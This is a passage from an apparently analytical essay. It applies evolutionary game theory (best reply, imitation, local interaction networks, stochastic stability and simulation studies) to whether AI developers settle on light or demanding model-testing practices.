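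Demanding testing can't spread this way. A lone demanding tester in a circle of light testers gets a payoff of 10, and its neighbours do best to keep testing lightly. Even a long run of demanding testers shrinks, because the company at each end has a neighbour that tests lightly and so switches to light testing.

In larger neighbourhoods, with *k* neighbours on each side, *k* light testers in a row are always enough to start the spread. The player next to them has *k* of its 2*k* neighbours using A, and one half is above the critical share q* whenever A is risk-dominant. Sometimes fewer are enough. With three neighbours on each side and q* = 0.3, two light testers suffice, because two out of six is 33%, which is above the 30% needed.

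### Radius and coradius

Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability…*, turned this kind of counting into a general method. The **basin of attraction** of a convention is the set of states from which best replies lead to it without further mistakes. Its **radius**, R, is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population out of the basin. Its **coradius**, CR, is the number of mistakes that will bring the population to the convention from the least favourable starting point. If

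R(all-A) > CR(all-A)

then all-A is the long-run convention, and the expected wait to reach it is at most of order ε^−CR as mistakes become rare.

On the circle, the coradius of all-A is at most *k*, because *k* light testers in a row can start the spread. For the radius, consider a block of *k* + 1 light testers in a row. Each has at least *k* light neighbours, so none of them leaves, and the block grows. To get out of the basin, mistakes must break up every such block, which takes at least one mistake for every *k* + 1 players, or about N/(k + 1) in all. As Weidenholzer shows, the radius is certain to be the larger number when

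N > (k + 1)²

That means more than 4 players if each has 2 neighbours, more than 9 if each has 4, and more than 36 if each has 10. Smaller circles may also select A, but the argument doesn't prove that they do. With 21 developers and q* = 0.3, the counts are as follows.

| Who deals with whom | Mistakes from all-B to all-A | Mistakes from all-A to all-B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with everyone | 6 | 14 |
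| Circle, two neighbours each | 1 | 11 |
| Circle, four neighbours each | 2 | At least 7 |

The population is predicted to end up at A in all three arrangements, including Ellison's circle. Ellison's new finding in 1993 was about how quickly it gets there.

### How long the population takes

On the circle, the expected wait until everyone plays A is of order ε^−k. When everyone deals with everyone, it is of order ε^−(N−1)q*. The first exponent depends only on each player's number of neighbours, while the second grows with the population. Suppose each player errs one time in twenty, so ε = 0.05 and 1/ε = 20.

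| Number of players | Everyone with everyone | Circle, two neighbours each | Circle, four neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 20^3 = 8,000 | 20 | 400 |
| 21 | 20^6 = 64 million | 20 | 400 |
| 101 | 20^30, about 10^39 | 20 | 400 |

These powers of 20 don't predict the number of periods, because "of order" leaves out a multiplier that can be large. There are 54,264 ways to pick six developers out of 21, and any six are enough. Six or more of the 21 err in the same period about once in 2,300 periods, which is more than 560 years if a period is a quarter of a year. With 101 developers, thirty or more err together about once in 900 trillion periods. On the circle with two neighbours each, one mistake can start the spread, and among 21 developers at least one errs in two periods out of three. A takes longer to spread around a larger circle, but more developers also make more mistakes for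 it to spread from, so the wait doesn't grow with the population.

Ellison concluded that history largely determines behaviour in large populations where anyone may meet anyone, but that the pull towards the risk-dominant practice may determine it where players have small sets of neighbours. If the same holds for testing, a large industry whose developers deal with only a few neighbours could not count on keeping the demanding practices it started with, because a few lapses could undo them within years.

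Local interaction isn't always faster, though. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, found that players who never make mistakes and reconsider in random order converge faster when everyone deals with everyone. This is compatible with Ellison's result, because local interaction speeds up the escape from B. Players who all face the same mix of partners quickly settle on whichever convention that mix favours, but if they settle on B, only a great many simultaneous mistakes will move them.

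### From the circle to the grid

On a square grid where each developer has four neighbours, A can no longer spread everywhere by best replies alone, because a demanding tester switches only when at least two of the four test lightly. *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* (Montanari and Saberi, 2008) describes how a cluster of adopters grows at most to fill the smallest rectangle that contains it. It then stops because every developer outside the rectangle has at most one adopter as a neighbour.

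A single mistake next to the rectangle restarts the spread. The players on either side of the new light tester then touch two light testers, one in the rectangle and one beside them, so they switch, and a new row fills in. Mistakes can also shrink the rectangle. In the running game, adding a row always takes one mistake, while removing a row of four or more takes at least two, so a block four players wide is more likely to grow than to shrink when mistakes are rare. Montanari and Saberi stress that the necessary size does not depend on the size of the population.

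Ellison's 2000 paper handles such cases with the **modified coradius**. Suppose the path from all-B to all-A takes three mistakes but passes through two resting states, each of which takes only one mistake to leave. The mistakes needn't happen together, because the population can stay in each resting state until the next mistake comes. The modified coradius therefore subtracts the radius of each resting state, which gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and a wait of order 20. The ordinary count of 3 would suggest a wait of order 20^3 = 8,000. A change that can proceed in small steps is therefore much faster than one that takes the same number of mistakes all at once.

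On the grid, A may take over even without continuing mistakes. Blume showed that when the critical share is below one quarter, two adjacent A-players are enough to convert everyone, and a single A-player does so four times out of five. The critical share in the running game is 0.3, just above that limit. But if a small random share of players on a very large grid start with A, some will by chance form clusters that can grow, and a result by Lee and Valentinyi suggests that A then takes over for any critical share below one half.

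### Which networks let a practice spread

Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, asked how much this depends on the shape of the network. For an infinite population of best-repliers who make no mistakes, he defined a network's **contagion threshold** as the highest critical share at which a practice can spread from a finite group to everyone. In the running game, A therefore spreads by best replies alone on any network whose threshold is above 0.3.

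| Network | Contagion threshold | Does A spread by best replies alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Line, two neighbours each | 1/2 | Yes |
| Grid, four neighbours each | 1/4 | No |
| Grid with diagonals, eight neighbours each | 3/8 | Yes |
| Chain of three-member groups, each member also tied to one player in each adjoining group | 1/4 | No |
| Hierarchy, two subordinates each | 1/3 | Yes |
| Hierarchy, three subordinates each | 1/4 | No |

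Having more neighbours can help or hinder A. Adding the diagonals to the grid doubles the number of neighbours and lets A spread, while giving each player in the hierarchy a third subordinate stops it. The threshold is close to one half when two conditions hold. First, a player's neighbours' neighbours are often its own neighbours, so the number of players within reach grows slowly with each step. Second, players far from the starting group all have roughly the same share of their ties pointing back towards it.

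Morris also proved that no network has a threshold above one half. A developer in the running game adopts B, demanding testing, only when more than 70% of its neighbours use it, so B cannot spread from a small group through a very large population by best replies alone on any network. A penalty on light testing can make B spread, but the size needed depends on the network. On a line, B spreads from neighbour to neighbour once the penalty exceeds 20, the same level at which B becomes risk-dominant. On the four-neighbour grid, B spreads only if a developer is willing to adopt it when just one of its four neighbours uses it, which requires a penalty above 45.

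### Groups that hold out

Although B can't spread, it can survive in a group whose members deal mostly with each other. Morris calls a group ***p*-cohesive** if at least a fraction *p* of each member's neighbours are also in the group. In the running game, a group surrounded by light testers keeps B if more than 70% of each member's neighbours are in the group.

Suppose five developers all deal with one another, and each also has one outside tie to a light tester. Four of each developer's five ties, or 80%, are then inside the group. Each earns 74 with B and would earn 64 with A, so the group stays with B. If each has two such outside ties, the inside share falls to four out of six, or 67%. B then earns 63 and A earns 67, so the group switches to A.

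| Ties each member has to outside light testers | Smallest group that keeps B, if all members deal with one another |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 |

Each developer in the group must reach 70%, not just the group on average. Suppose four of the five developers have one outside tie and the fifth has two. The fifth has only four demanding partners out of six, so it switches to light testing. That leaves each of the others with three demanding partners out of five, and they switch too. A group of careful testers can collapse because one member takes on one more light-testing partner.

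Cohesion protects a group much better against its neighbours' choices than against its own members' mistakes. In the group of five with one outside tie each, a single lapse inside leaves the other members with two light partners out of five, which is above the critical share. If they reconsider before the lapsed member switches back, the whole group switches to light testing. A group of eleven with one outside tie each could withstand two lapses, because the other members would have three light partners out of eleven, or 27%, which is below the critical share.

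Montanari and Saberi show that large, dense groups with few outside ties slow the move to the risk-dominant practice. Players in their model sometimes err, but less often when an error would reduce their payoff more. On networks where players deal only with others nearby, such as a line, a grid or a three-dimensional lattice, the wait for everyone to adopt A does not grow exponentially with the population. On random networks the wait does grow exponentially, even if each player has few neighbours. The proof requires players to have enough ties relative to the strength of their bias towards A, and four ties each are enough in the running game. Montanari and Saberi conclude that neither the number of neighbours nor the total number of ties determines the speed. A small neighbourhood is therefore not enough to ensure a fast transition, although one could naturally infer from Ellison's result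 that it is.

Montanari and Saberi also consider small-world networks, which add random long-distance ties to a grid. If the extra ties mostly reach nearby players, A spreads across most of the network and then stalls at small, tightly linked pockets. If many reach far away and the bias towards A is weak, A takes exponentially long to spread. The bias in the running game is fairly strong, so A can still spread if long-distance ties are not too common. A developer on a circle next to a large block of light testers has half of its local ties inside the block. It switches if those ties exceed 30% of all its ties, which happens when fewer than 40% of its ties are long-distance.

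Young, whose result Morris reports, showed that the population moves quickly to the risk-dominant practice if every player belongs to some small, close-knit group, even if the groups have no ties to each other. Each group needs only a few mistakes to switch on its own. A demanding convention would be much better protected in one large, closely connected block of developers than in several separate small groups.

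### Which mistakes are likely?

So far, every player has been equally likely to err whatever the others are doing. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed that the long-run outcome depends on this assumption. If mistake rates can vary with the state of the population, suitably chosen small rates can make either convention in the running game the long-run one.

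Weidenholzer illustrates the point with 101 players who all interact with one another and a critical share of 0.4. If players are equally likely to err in both states, moving from all-B to all-A takes 40 mistakes and moving back takes 60, so the population settles on A. The result changes if players are dissatisfied at all-A and err there with probability ε, but are content at all-B and err there only with probability ε². Leaving all-A still has a probability of about ε^60, but leaving all-B takes 40 mistakes with probability ε² each, or about ε^80, so B becomes the long-run convention. This requires a large difference in error rates. At ε = 0.05, a dissatisfied player errs twenty times as often as a contented one, and the ratio grows as ε shrinks. Doubling the error rate at all-A would not change the long-run convention.

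Whether AI developers are more likely to depart from light or from demanding testing depends on why they depart. Kolstad, in *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, argues that players who pay attention to how much they would lose by a mistake make fewer mistakes at the risk-dominant convention. In the running game, a developer loses 70 points by leaving all-A alone and 30 by leaving all-B alone, so on this view mistakes favour A even more than they would if they were uniform. Deliberate experiments may favour B. Developers at all-A know that they would all earn more at all-B, and one of them may adopt demanding tests in the hope that others will follow, as Amodei did when he committed Anthropic to outside evaluators. Nobody at all-B has a similar reason to try A. A company's management usually chooses its testing policy deliberately, so experiments deserve more weight here than in trembling-hand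 models. But managers under pressure to release a model may also choose to leave all-B and accept the loss of 30 points.

Local interaction answers Bergin and Lipman, but only for large populations. Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi proved in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations* that for any pattern of mistake rates, there is a population size beyond which the risk-dominant practice is the only long-run convention. In a circle of *N* players, getting into all-A takes at most *k* mistakes, however large *N* is, while getting out takes at least about N/(k + 1). If mistakes at all-B have probability ε², getting in counts as 2*k* mistakes instead of *k*. For *k* = 2 that is 4, compared with at least 34 to get out of all-A in a circle of 101 players. A more lopsided pattern of mistake rates requires a larger circle for the same result.

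### More than two practices

Kim and Wong (2010), in *Long-run equilibria with dominated strategies*, found another way to overturn the prediction. They add a practice that no sensible player would choose, because every other practice gives a better result whatever the neighbours do. Adding it can make either convention the long-run one.

For testing, the added practice C might be releasing models with no tests at all. Suppose an untested model causes a scandal, and customers then abandon any company that deals with its maker and has no outside check of its own. If 21 developers all deal with one another and one switches from A to C by mistake, each of the others now has 19 light partners and one untested one. A company that adopts B loses 70 points with each light partner, or 1,330 in total, but is protected from the scandal. If that protection is worth more than 1,330 points, the other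 20 companies switch to B, and the one that caused the scandal soon does too. A single mistake is then enough to move everyone from A to B, while moving everyone back still takes six mistakes.

The example shows how contrived the third practice must be in a large population, since the scandal has to outweigh the combined losses with all the other partners. On the circle, the third practice fails because the players it displaces return to A. Weidenholzer follows a single C-player among A-players who have two neighbours each. Its neighbours switch to B, then it does too, and the three B-players switch back to A one by one under the influence of the A-players on either side. With five or more players, all-A survives. Weidenholzer (2012), in *Long-run equilibria, dominated strategies, and local interactions*, proves that added practices don't change the outcome on circles and grids if interaction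 is sufficiently local, but that they can again reverse it on a circle with a "central" interaction structure.

Adding a practice that players might sensibly choose can also make the network affect which practice the population settles on, as well as how fast. Weidenholzer's survey discusses an example by Young with three practices, here called X, Y and Z. X is the better bet against Y alone and against Z alone, but Y is the best reply to an even mixture of X and Z. When everyone deals with everyone, a large population settles on Y. On a circle where each player has two neighbours, one mistake is enough for Y to replace Z, and another is enough for X to replace Y. No single mistake dislodges X, so the population settles on X. The two models are certain to agree only if some practice is the best reply whenever at least half of a player's neighbours use it. Developers can choose among several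 levels of outside assurance, so the two-practice game may hide such a disagreement.

### A handful of developers

Ellison's result is strongest when the population is large and neighbourhoods are small, and the leading AI developers meet neither condition. If the six companies that promised the White House to hire auditors all deal with one another, they fit the model by Kandori, Mailath and Rob, with a small population. If two of them tested lightly, A would become the best reply for the other four, because each would see two of its five neighbours (40%) playing A. Moving from all-A to all-B would take four companies switching to B.

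With so few players, the long wait disappears even without local interaction. At ε = 0.05, two or more of six companies err in the same period about once in 30 periods, or once in seven or eight years if a period is a quarter. Four or more do so about once in 11,600 periods. A group of six that started with demanding tests could therefore lose them within about a decade, while one that started with light tests would almost never leave them through independent mistakes. Over the few years that concern regulators, the starting point matters a great deal and favours the industry's existing practice.

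With few players, the replies to Bergin and Lipman and to Kim and Wong also no longer apply. The next table again uses mistake probabilities of ε² at all-B and ε at all-A, so each mistake at all-B counts double.

| Developers, all dealing with one another | Mistakes from all-B to all-A | The same, counted double | Mistakes from all-A to all-B | Long-run convention with unequal mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
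| 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | B |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Neither clearly favoured |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 5 | A |

A merger or a new entrant could reverse this prediction. It would also take a much smaller scandal to make six developers adopt B than to make 21 do so. Among six, each developer has four light partners besides the one with the untested model, so the others would adopt B if protection were worth more than 280 points, compared with 1,330 among 21.

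The assumption of independent mistakes fits a small industry worst. Four of six companies will hardly ever adopt demanding tests in the same quarter by coincidence, but they can do it by signing an agreement, and six companies are few enough to negotiate one. If an agreement actually moves at least four of them to B at the same time, best replies can then bring in the other two and sustain the new convention. Ellison's players can neither make such an agreement nor drop a partner whose testing they dislike. The result applies better to the many smaller companies that build AI products, each of which deals with a few suppliers and customers and cannot organise the rest.

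## If developers copy the most successful: theory and simulation

A developer that copies the most successful company it can see may choose demanding testing (B) where a best-replier would not. No light tester (A) can earn the 90 that a demanding tester earns when its partners are also demanding. A developer that sees a company earning 90 will therefore choose B, even if all its own partners use A and the switch cuts its earnings to 10.

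So whether B spreads depends on whether every developer in some neighbourhood uses it, and on who can see that neighbourhood. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) reports that on Ellison's circle, best reply with occasional mistakes leads to the risk-dominant practice, while some forms of imitation lead to the efficient one. The outcome of imitation depends on whose payoffs a player sees and how the player compares them.

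### Chance partners

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, studied imitation in a population without fixed neighbours. In each period, players pair off at random, play once, and then copy strategies that earned high payoffs. Suppose that 20 developers all test lightly and two of them try B by mistake. Usually each of the two meets a light tester, earns 10 and goes back to A. But if they meet each other, both earn 90, more than any light tester can. Every developer that reconsiders then copies them, so two mistakes and a lucky pairing can move the whole population from A to B.

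Moving the population back from demanding testing is much harder. A single neighbouring pair of demanding testers still earns 90, and the others copy them again, so at least one member of every such pair has to err, which takes ten mistakes among 20 developers. B is therefore the long-run convention in any population of six or more, at least in the simplified version that Weidenholzer uses, where players copy whoever earned the most. In the original model, players copy the practice with the higher average payoff, and B is still the long-run convention if the population is large enough.

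Robson and Vega-Redondo describe the move to B as relatively fast, which is consistent with the running example. If each of 20 developers makes a mistake one time in twenty, two mistaken developers meet about once in 40 periods, or once in ten years if a period lasts three months. Mistakes break up all ten demanding pairs in the same period about once in 13 billion periods.

B wins here because developers rarely deal with each other. In the model by Kandori, Mailath and Rob, everyone deals with everyone in every period. Two demanding testers among 20 would then each have one demanding partner and 18 light ones. They would average a payoff of about 14, and nobody would copy them. Players imitate in both models, but two isolated demanding testers can look successful only when chance decides who meets.

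That luck has to last until everyone has switched. Miękisz's *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* keeps Robson and Vega-Redondo's comparison of averages but lets only one player reconsider at a time. Two demanding testers who meet may then win over one more company. In the next period, companies are paired at random again, the three demanding testers probably all meet light ones, and B's average drops to 10. For any fixed low rate of mistakes, a large enough population ends up using A nearly all the time. If everyone reconsiders at once, B wins instead. Companies rarely rewrite their testing policies in the same week, so the gradual version seems more realistic.

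Small populations can also favour A when players compare averages. Suppose a light tester earns *x* when it meets a demanding one. Miękisz shows that a single lapse from all-B is enough to bring in A when the number of players is below

(2 × 90 − x − 10) / (90 − x)

In the running game *x* is 60 and the limit is about 3.7, so the limit hardly matters. If *x* were 85, the limit would be 17. In a group of 16, just under that limit, a lone light tester would earn 85, while the other 15 would average 84.7 because one of them happened to be matched with it. They would all copy the light tester, although each would have earned more if nobody had tested lightly.

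Developers may also see only part of the industry. In *Coordination under Global Random Interaction and Local Imitation*, Khan (2013) models players who can meet anyone but observe only their contacts in a network. All-B is always a long-run convention, but all-A can be one too. In one of Khan's examples with ten players, the first player observes only the second. Two players lapse to A and meet partners who play B, so they earn 60 each and their partners earn 10. The first player is one of those partners. It sees only the second player's 60 and switches to A. With the right sequence of chance meetings, A then spreads from contact to contact through the whole group.

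Khan proves that all-B is the only long-run convention if every player observes at least four others, or if all players observe the same number. The requirement of four can hardly be loosened. In another example with 12 players, eight observe four others and four observe three, yet two mistakes can still bring in A. But such examples depend on a very unlikely series of pairings. The theory counts only mistakes and ignores how unlikely the pairings are, so it probably overstates the danger to B over any period that matters to an industry.

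### Copiers on the circle

Most companies deal with the same evaluators, suppliers and customers from one quarter to the next, so a model with fixed neighbours may describe them better than one with random meetings. *Imitation, local interactions, and efficiency* (Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer, 2006) places players who copy the most successful on Ellison's circle, where each sees only the players it deals with. With one partner on each side (*k* = 1), three adjacent demanding testers surrounded by light ones produce these payoffs.

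| Practice | A | A | B | B | B | A | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 80 | 70 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 70 | 80 |

The light tester at the border earns 70, and its neighbours earn 80 and 50. It stays with A because the developer earning 90 is two places away and out of its sight. The demanding testers can all see the 90, so they stay with B, and the block stays the same size.

Light testing (A) becomes established more easily than demanding testing (B). If one developer in a circle of demanding testers lapses, it earns 60, while its two partners, each now with one light partner, earn 50. The lapsed developer sees nobody doing better than itself, so it stays with A. Each partner sees a developer on its other side earning 90, so it stays with B. The lapse therefore persists, and so does the next one. Once the lapses leave no three demanding testers in a row, nobody earns 90 and the remaining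 demanding testers switch to A.

Demanding testers need three adjacent mistakes to get established among light ones. A single demanding tester earns 10, and two side by side earn 50 each while their light neighbours earn 70, so they switch back. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer therefore find that A is the long-run convention when each player has two neighbours and observes only them. For such players, copying the best leads to the same convention as best reply.

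The result changes if each developer can see two places away instead of one. The light tester at the border of the block now sees the developer in the middle earning 90 and switches to B. The next light tester can then see a developer earning 90 and switches too, so B spreads round the circle. A lone light tester among demanding ones can also see developers earning 90, so it switches back instead of remaining a light tester. The next table compares the three cases for 21 developers with two partners each.

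| Rule | What each developer sees | Mistakes needed to leave all-B | Mistakes needed to leave all-A | Long-run convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply | Its partners' choices | 1 | 11 | A |
| Copy-the-best | Itself and its partners | 1 | 3 | A |
| Copy-the-best | Two companies on each side | 7 | 3 | B |

Seven mistakes are needed in the last case because a single surviving group of three demanding testers is enough to convert everyone else again. But B arrives more slowly here than A does in Ellison's model. If each developer errs one time in twenty, three adjacent developers err together about once in 400 periods, or once a century if a period is three months.

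An agreement could shorten that wait. Three neighbouring companies that adopted demanding tests together, and kept them for a few periods, would start the spread without relying on chance timing. Among best-repliers, such a block would shrink from both ends and disappear. A small pact is therefore much more worthwhile among copiers than among best-repliers, provided that outsiders can see how well the middle company is doing.

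### When information reaches beyond interaction

The same argument works with more neighbours. In Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2008), in *Contagion and efficiency*, players deal with *k* others on each side but see *m* others on each side, with *m* larger than *k*. In a block of 2*k* + 1 demanding testers, the one in the middle has only demanding partners and earns 90. The nearest light tester is *k* + 1 places from it, just too far to deal with it but near enough to see it. So B spreads, and 2*k* + 1 mistakes are enough to start the process. To get rid of B, mistakes must break up every block of that size, which takes at least about N/(2k + 1) of them. B is therefore certain to be the long-run convention when

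N > (2k + 1)²

That means more than 9 players if each has 2 partners, more than 25 if each has 4, and more than 121 if each has 10. Smaller circles may also settle on B, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer extend the result to networks of any shape. It then holds if the network contains more non-overlapping neighbourhoods than its smallest neighbourhood has players. Information must also pass smoothly through the network, as it does when players learn how their neighbours' neighbours are doing. Companies might learn this from shared evaluators, from customers who also buy from other developers, or from staff who change jobs.

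When developers copy the most successful and can see beyond their own partners, separate groups protect a demanding convention better than one large, closely connected block, because a group that still tests demandingly can show the others how successful that is. The single block protects the convention best when developers instead choose the best reply to their partners' practices.

Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2010), in *Imitation and the Role of Information in Overcoming Coordination Failures*, found the same pattern in a harsher kind of game. In a weakest-link game, a player's payoff rises with the lowest effort in its neighbourhood and falls with its own effort. Shared test questions could work like this. If one company lets them leak into its training data, its partners' results lose their value too, however careful the partners were. The careless company then does better than its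 partners, because they all suffer from the leak but it has saved the expense of taking care.

In such games, players who see only their partners always end up at the lowest effort, whatever the shape of the network. A player who slacks off sees nobody earning more and never changes back, so lapses accumulate one at a time. If players can see beyond their partners, the efficient, high-effort outcome can prevail, but only if the number of non-overlapping neighbourhoods exceeds the number of players in the smallest one, counting the player at its centre. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer give the example of a firm of 13 people. If a board of five oversees two large work groups, the firm has only two non-overlapping neighbourhoods and the smallest contains five people, so low effort prevails. Splitting the staff into four smaller groups gives the firm four such neighbourhoods, the smallest containing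 three people, so high effort prevails.

Copying can support demanding tests where best reply never would. In the prisoner's dilemma considered earlier, a light tester earns 95 when all its partners are demanding, so a best-replier always chooses A. Suppose the 21 developers on the circle play that game, each with two partners and able to see two places on either side. A light tester next to a demanding trio earns 87.5, the average of 80 and 95, and can see the middle member of the trio earning 90. If all developers reconsider together, they soon all adopt B. If one later lapses to A, it earns 95, and the four companies that can see it copy it. All five then have light partners, so their earnings fall below 90 and the light pocket shrinks again. It keeps changing between one, three and five members without taking over the circle.

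Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked, whose work Weidenholzer discusses, also found that imitation among players on a circle can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. The doubt about whether testing is a coordination game therefore matters less if developers copy their most successful neighbours than if they choose the best reply to what their neighbours do.

### How many partners?

Copiers who get information only from their own partners can still settle on B if they have enough partners. In a block of 2*k* demanding testers, each of the two in the middle has 2*k* − 1 demanding partners and one light one. The most successful light tester has only light partners.

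Measure payoffs from the 10 that a demanding tester gets beside a light one, and count the 80 points between 10 and 90 as one unit. A demanding tester in the middle of the block then earns 2*k* − 1 in total. A light tester among light testers earns 70/80, or 0.875, from each of its 2*k* partners, which makes 1.75*k*. The light testers at the border, who can see both, switch to B if

2k − 1 > 1.75k

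This holds only when each developer has at least five partners on each side (*k* > 4). With five, a developer in the middle of the block averages 82 per partner, against 80 for the best light tester. With four, both average 80.

The population must also be large. Starting the spread of B takes up to 2*k* mistakes, and reversing it takes at least one mistake for every 2*k* developers, so B is certain to be the long-run convention if N > 4k². For *k* = 5, that means more than 100 developers. B therefore does best when neighbourhoods are of intermediate size, as Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer concluded in 2006. Two partners are too few to make any demanding tester's success visible to outsiders, and if everyone deals with everyone, no group of demanding testers can be sheltered from the rest.

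These results all assume that players copy the practice with the single highest payoff they see. *Imitation, local interaction, and coordination* (Chen, Chow and Wu, 2013) instead has players with two neighbours copy the practice with the highest *average* payoff. Under some conditions both practices coexist in the long run, and otherwise A takes over.

Coexistence can arise at the edge of a demanding block. The last demanding tester earns 50 and its demanding neighbour earns 90, so it sees demanding testing average 70. The light tester on its other side also earns 70, an exact tie. If light testing earned slightly more, the last demanding tester would switch. If it earned slightly less, the demanding tester would keep its practice. The light tester across the border would also keep its own, because it sees light testing average 75 and demanding testing only 50, so neither practice could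 spread. A developer that averages over several companies gives less weight to the one outstanding success on which demanding testing relies.

### The leading developers

The theorems about wider information don't help when six companies all deal with one another, because each already deals with every company it could learn from. Suppose all six copy the best performer among them, and two of them test lightly. Each light tester has one light partner and four demanding ones, and earns 64. The other four companies have two light partners each and earn 58, so everyone copies the light testers.

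| Light testers among the six | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Practice that everyone copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 74 | B |
| 2 | 64 | 58 | A |
| 3 | 68 | 42 | A |
| 4 | 72 | 26 | A |
| 5 | 76 | 10 | A |

Two lapses are enough to bring in A, as under best reply, but bringing back B takes five companies instead of four, so copying makes light testing slightly harder to dislodge in a group of six. With a mistake rate of one in twenty, five or more of the six would err together about once in 560,000 periods, while the four or more needed under best reply would do so about once in 11,600. An agreement among four of the six could bring in the other two if they were best-repliers. Among copiers it would collapse, because the two companies outside it would earn 64 and the four inside only 58.

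B would do better if the companies dealt with each other only occasionally. If the six met only in random pairs, with each company in one pair at a time, two mistakes could bring in B and removing it would take three. That margin is narrow, and the result assumes that the leading developers affect each other far less regularly than competitors selling similar products do.

Smaller companies that build on AI models fit the theorems better, since there are many of them and each deals with only a few others. If they can see how their partners' partners are doing, and the payoffs resemble those of the running game, copying the most successful favours demanding tests.

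### A million simulated populations

The theorems describe what happens as mistakes become extremely rare, and many of them give only sufficient conditions. *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi, 2021) explored cases the theorems leave open with about 1.12 million computer simulations. Each simulation ran for 200,000 periods and had 20 to 60 players on a circle, who copied the player with the highest payoff they could see and made mistakes at a rate of 1% to 10%. The researchers drew the number of partners and the range of sight at random. In some runs players interacted with all their partners in every period, and in others only with a random selection.

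The payoffs were the same throughout. Two B-players earned 1 each, two A-players earned 0.7 each, and in a mixed pair the A-player earned 0.5 and the B-player 0. The critical share in this game is about 0.42, compared with 0.3 in the running game, so A has less of an advantage here. The table gives the time spent at all-B as a share of the total time spent at all-A or all-B.

| Condition | Time at all-B when it holds | Time at all-B when it does not |
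|---|---|---|
| Players see beyond their partners (m > k) | 74.7% | 39.0% |
| The network is large, N > (2k + 1)² | 93.6% | 51.3% |
| Both | 99.2% | 51.1% |

The 99.2% figure strongly supports the theorem on wider information, because mistakes in these runs were far from vanishingly rare. Letting players see beyond their own partners mattered, but extending their view further brought no additional benefit. How players broke ties and whether they all reconsidered at once made almost no difference, although such technical choices sometimes determine whether a theorem holds.

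Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mainly conclude that more interaction leads to less efficiency. B did worse when players had more partners and when they dealt with a larger share of them in each period. With wider information, B's share was 85.5% when players dealt with a random selection of their partners and 63.9% when they dealt with all of them. Without wider information, the shares were 51.7% and 26.4%. Random selection probably helps through the mechanism Robson and Vega-Redondo identified, in which a demanding tester sometimes happens to deal only with other demanding testers, and its high payoff leads others to copy it.

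The harm from having more partners is consistent with the theorem that copiers need a large enough neighbourhood to settle on B, because the theorem also requires a large enough population. With the payoffs in the simulations, the theorem requires at least two partners on each side, since 2*k* − 1 must exceed 1.4*k*. It also requires more than 4*k*² players, which is 16 for *k* = 2, 36 for *k* = 3 and 64 for *k* = 4. No simulation had more than 60 players, so the guarantee did not apply beyond *k* = 3, but *k* went as high as 29. Most of the simulations were therefore in the range where adding a partner makes a demanding block harder to assemble and leaves room for fewer such blocks. In the running game, which has a stronger bias towards A, the guarantee begins only at *k* = 5 and would not apply to any population of 60.

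*Imitation, network size, and efficiency* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi, 2020), a companion study of more than 100,000 simulations, found that B often prevails even when the population is smaller than the 4*k*² the condition requires, and that its success declines gradually below that size.

Starting conditions mattered even over 200,000 periods, or 50,000 years of quarterly decisions. Each simulated player began with A or B at random. When more than half began with B, the population spent 74.0% of its time at all-B, compared with 37.1% when more than half began with A. The effects of partners and information remained after controlling for starting conditions. But an industry in which almost everyone starts by testing lightly is much further from B than a typical starting point in the simulations, and has far less time to get there.

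### Can developers see who is successful?

So far, a company's payoff has depended only on its testing practice and its partners, but real earnings depend on much else. In the running game, the best-placed demanding tester earns 90 points, only 10 more than the best-placed light tester. If that light tester earned an extra 15 points from a popular product, its total would be 95, and copiers would adopt its testing practice along with whatever else they admired about it. The same could happen in favour of B if the company with the popular product tested demandingly. When earnings differ between companies by much more than the effect of testing, companies copy whichever testing practice the most profitable company happens to use.

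Accidents create a more systematic bias. Suppose light testing earns a developer 100 in nine periods out of ten and −100 in the tenth, when a dangerous ability that the tests missed causes an expensive accident. Its average is

(9 × 100 − 100) / 10 = 80

Demanding testing always earns 90. A developer that knew the payoffs from both practices would choose demanding testing, but one that compares a light tester with a demanding tester in a single period sees the light tester earn more 90% of the time.

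Seeing more companies makes this worse if the developer copies the highest payoff in view. If accidents strike light testers independently, the chance that at least one has had a good period is 99% with two in view and 99.9% with three. Seeing more companies favoured B in the theorems and simulations, but here it favours A, because the highest payoff belongs to a lucky light tester instead of a sheltered demanding one.

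A longer memory helps, but less than one might expect. Even over ten periods, a light tester has a 35% chance of avoiding any accident and still averaging 100. One accident in that time would lower its average to 80.

| What the developer compares with the demanding tester's 90 | Chance that light testing looks better |
|---|---|
| One light tester, one period | 90% |
| One light tester, average of ten periods | 35% |
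| One light tester, average of twenty periods | 12% |
| Best of five light testers, averages of ten periods | 88% |
| Average of all five light testers over ten periods | 11% |

The rules in the last two rows use the same information. A developer that copies the company with the best of the five records will usually copy one that has had no accidents, whereas a developer that pools the records will usually find that light testing does worse. Averaging weakened B on the circle because it hid the success of the developer in the middle of a demanding block. When accidents are rare, averaging protects B because it stops developers from judging a practice by one lucky company.

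A short record is more misleading when accidents are rarer and more expensive. If light testing earned 100 in 99 periods out of 100 and lost 1,900 in the remaining one, its average would still be 80, but in 99% of periods it would look better than demanding testing. An industry only a few years old might not yet have had a bad period.

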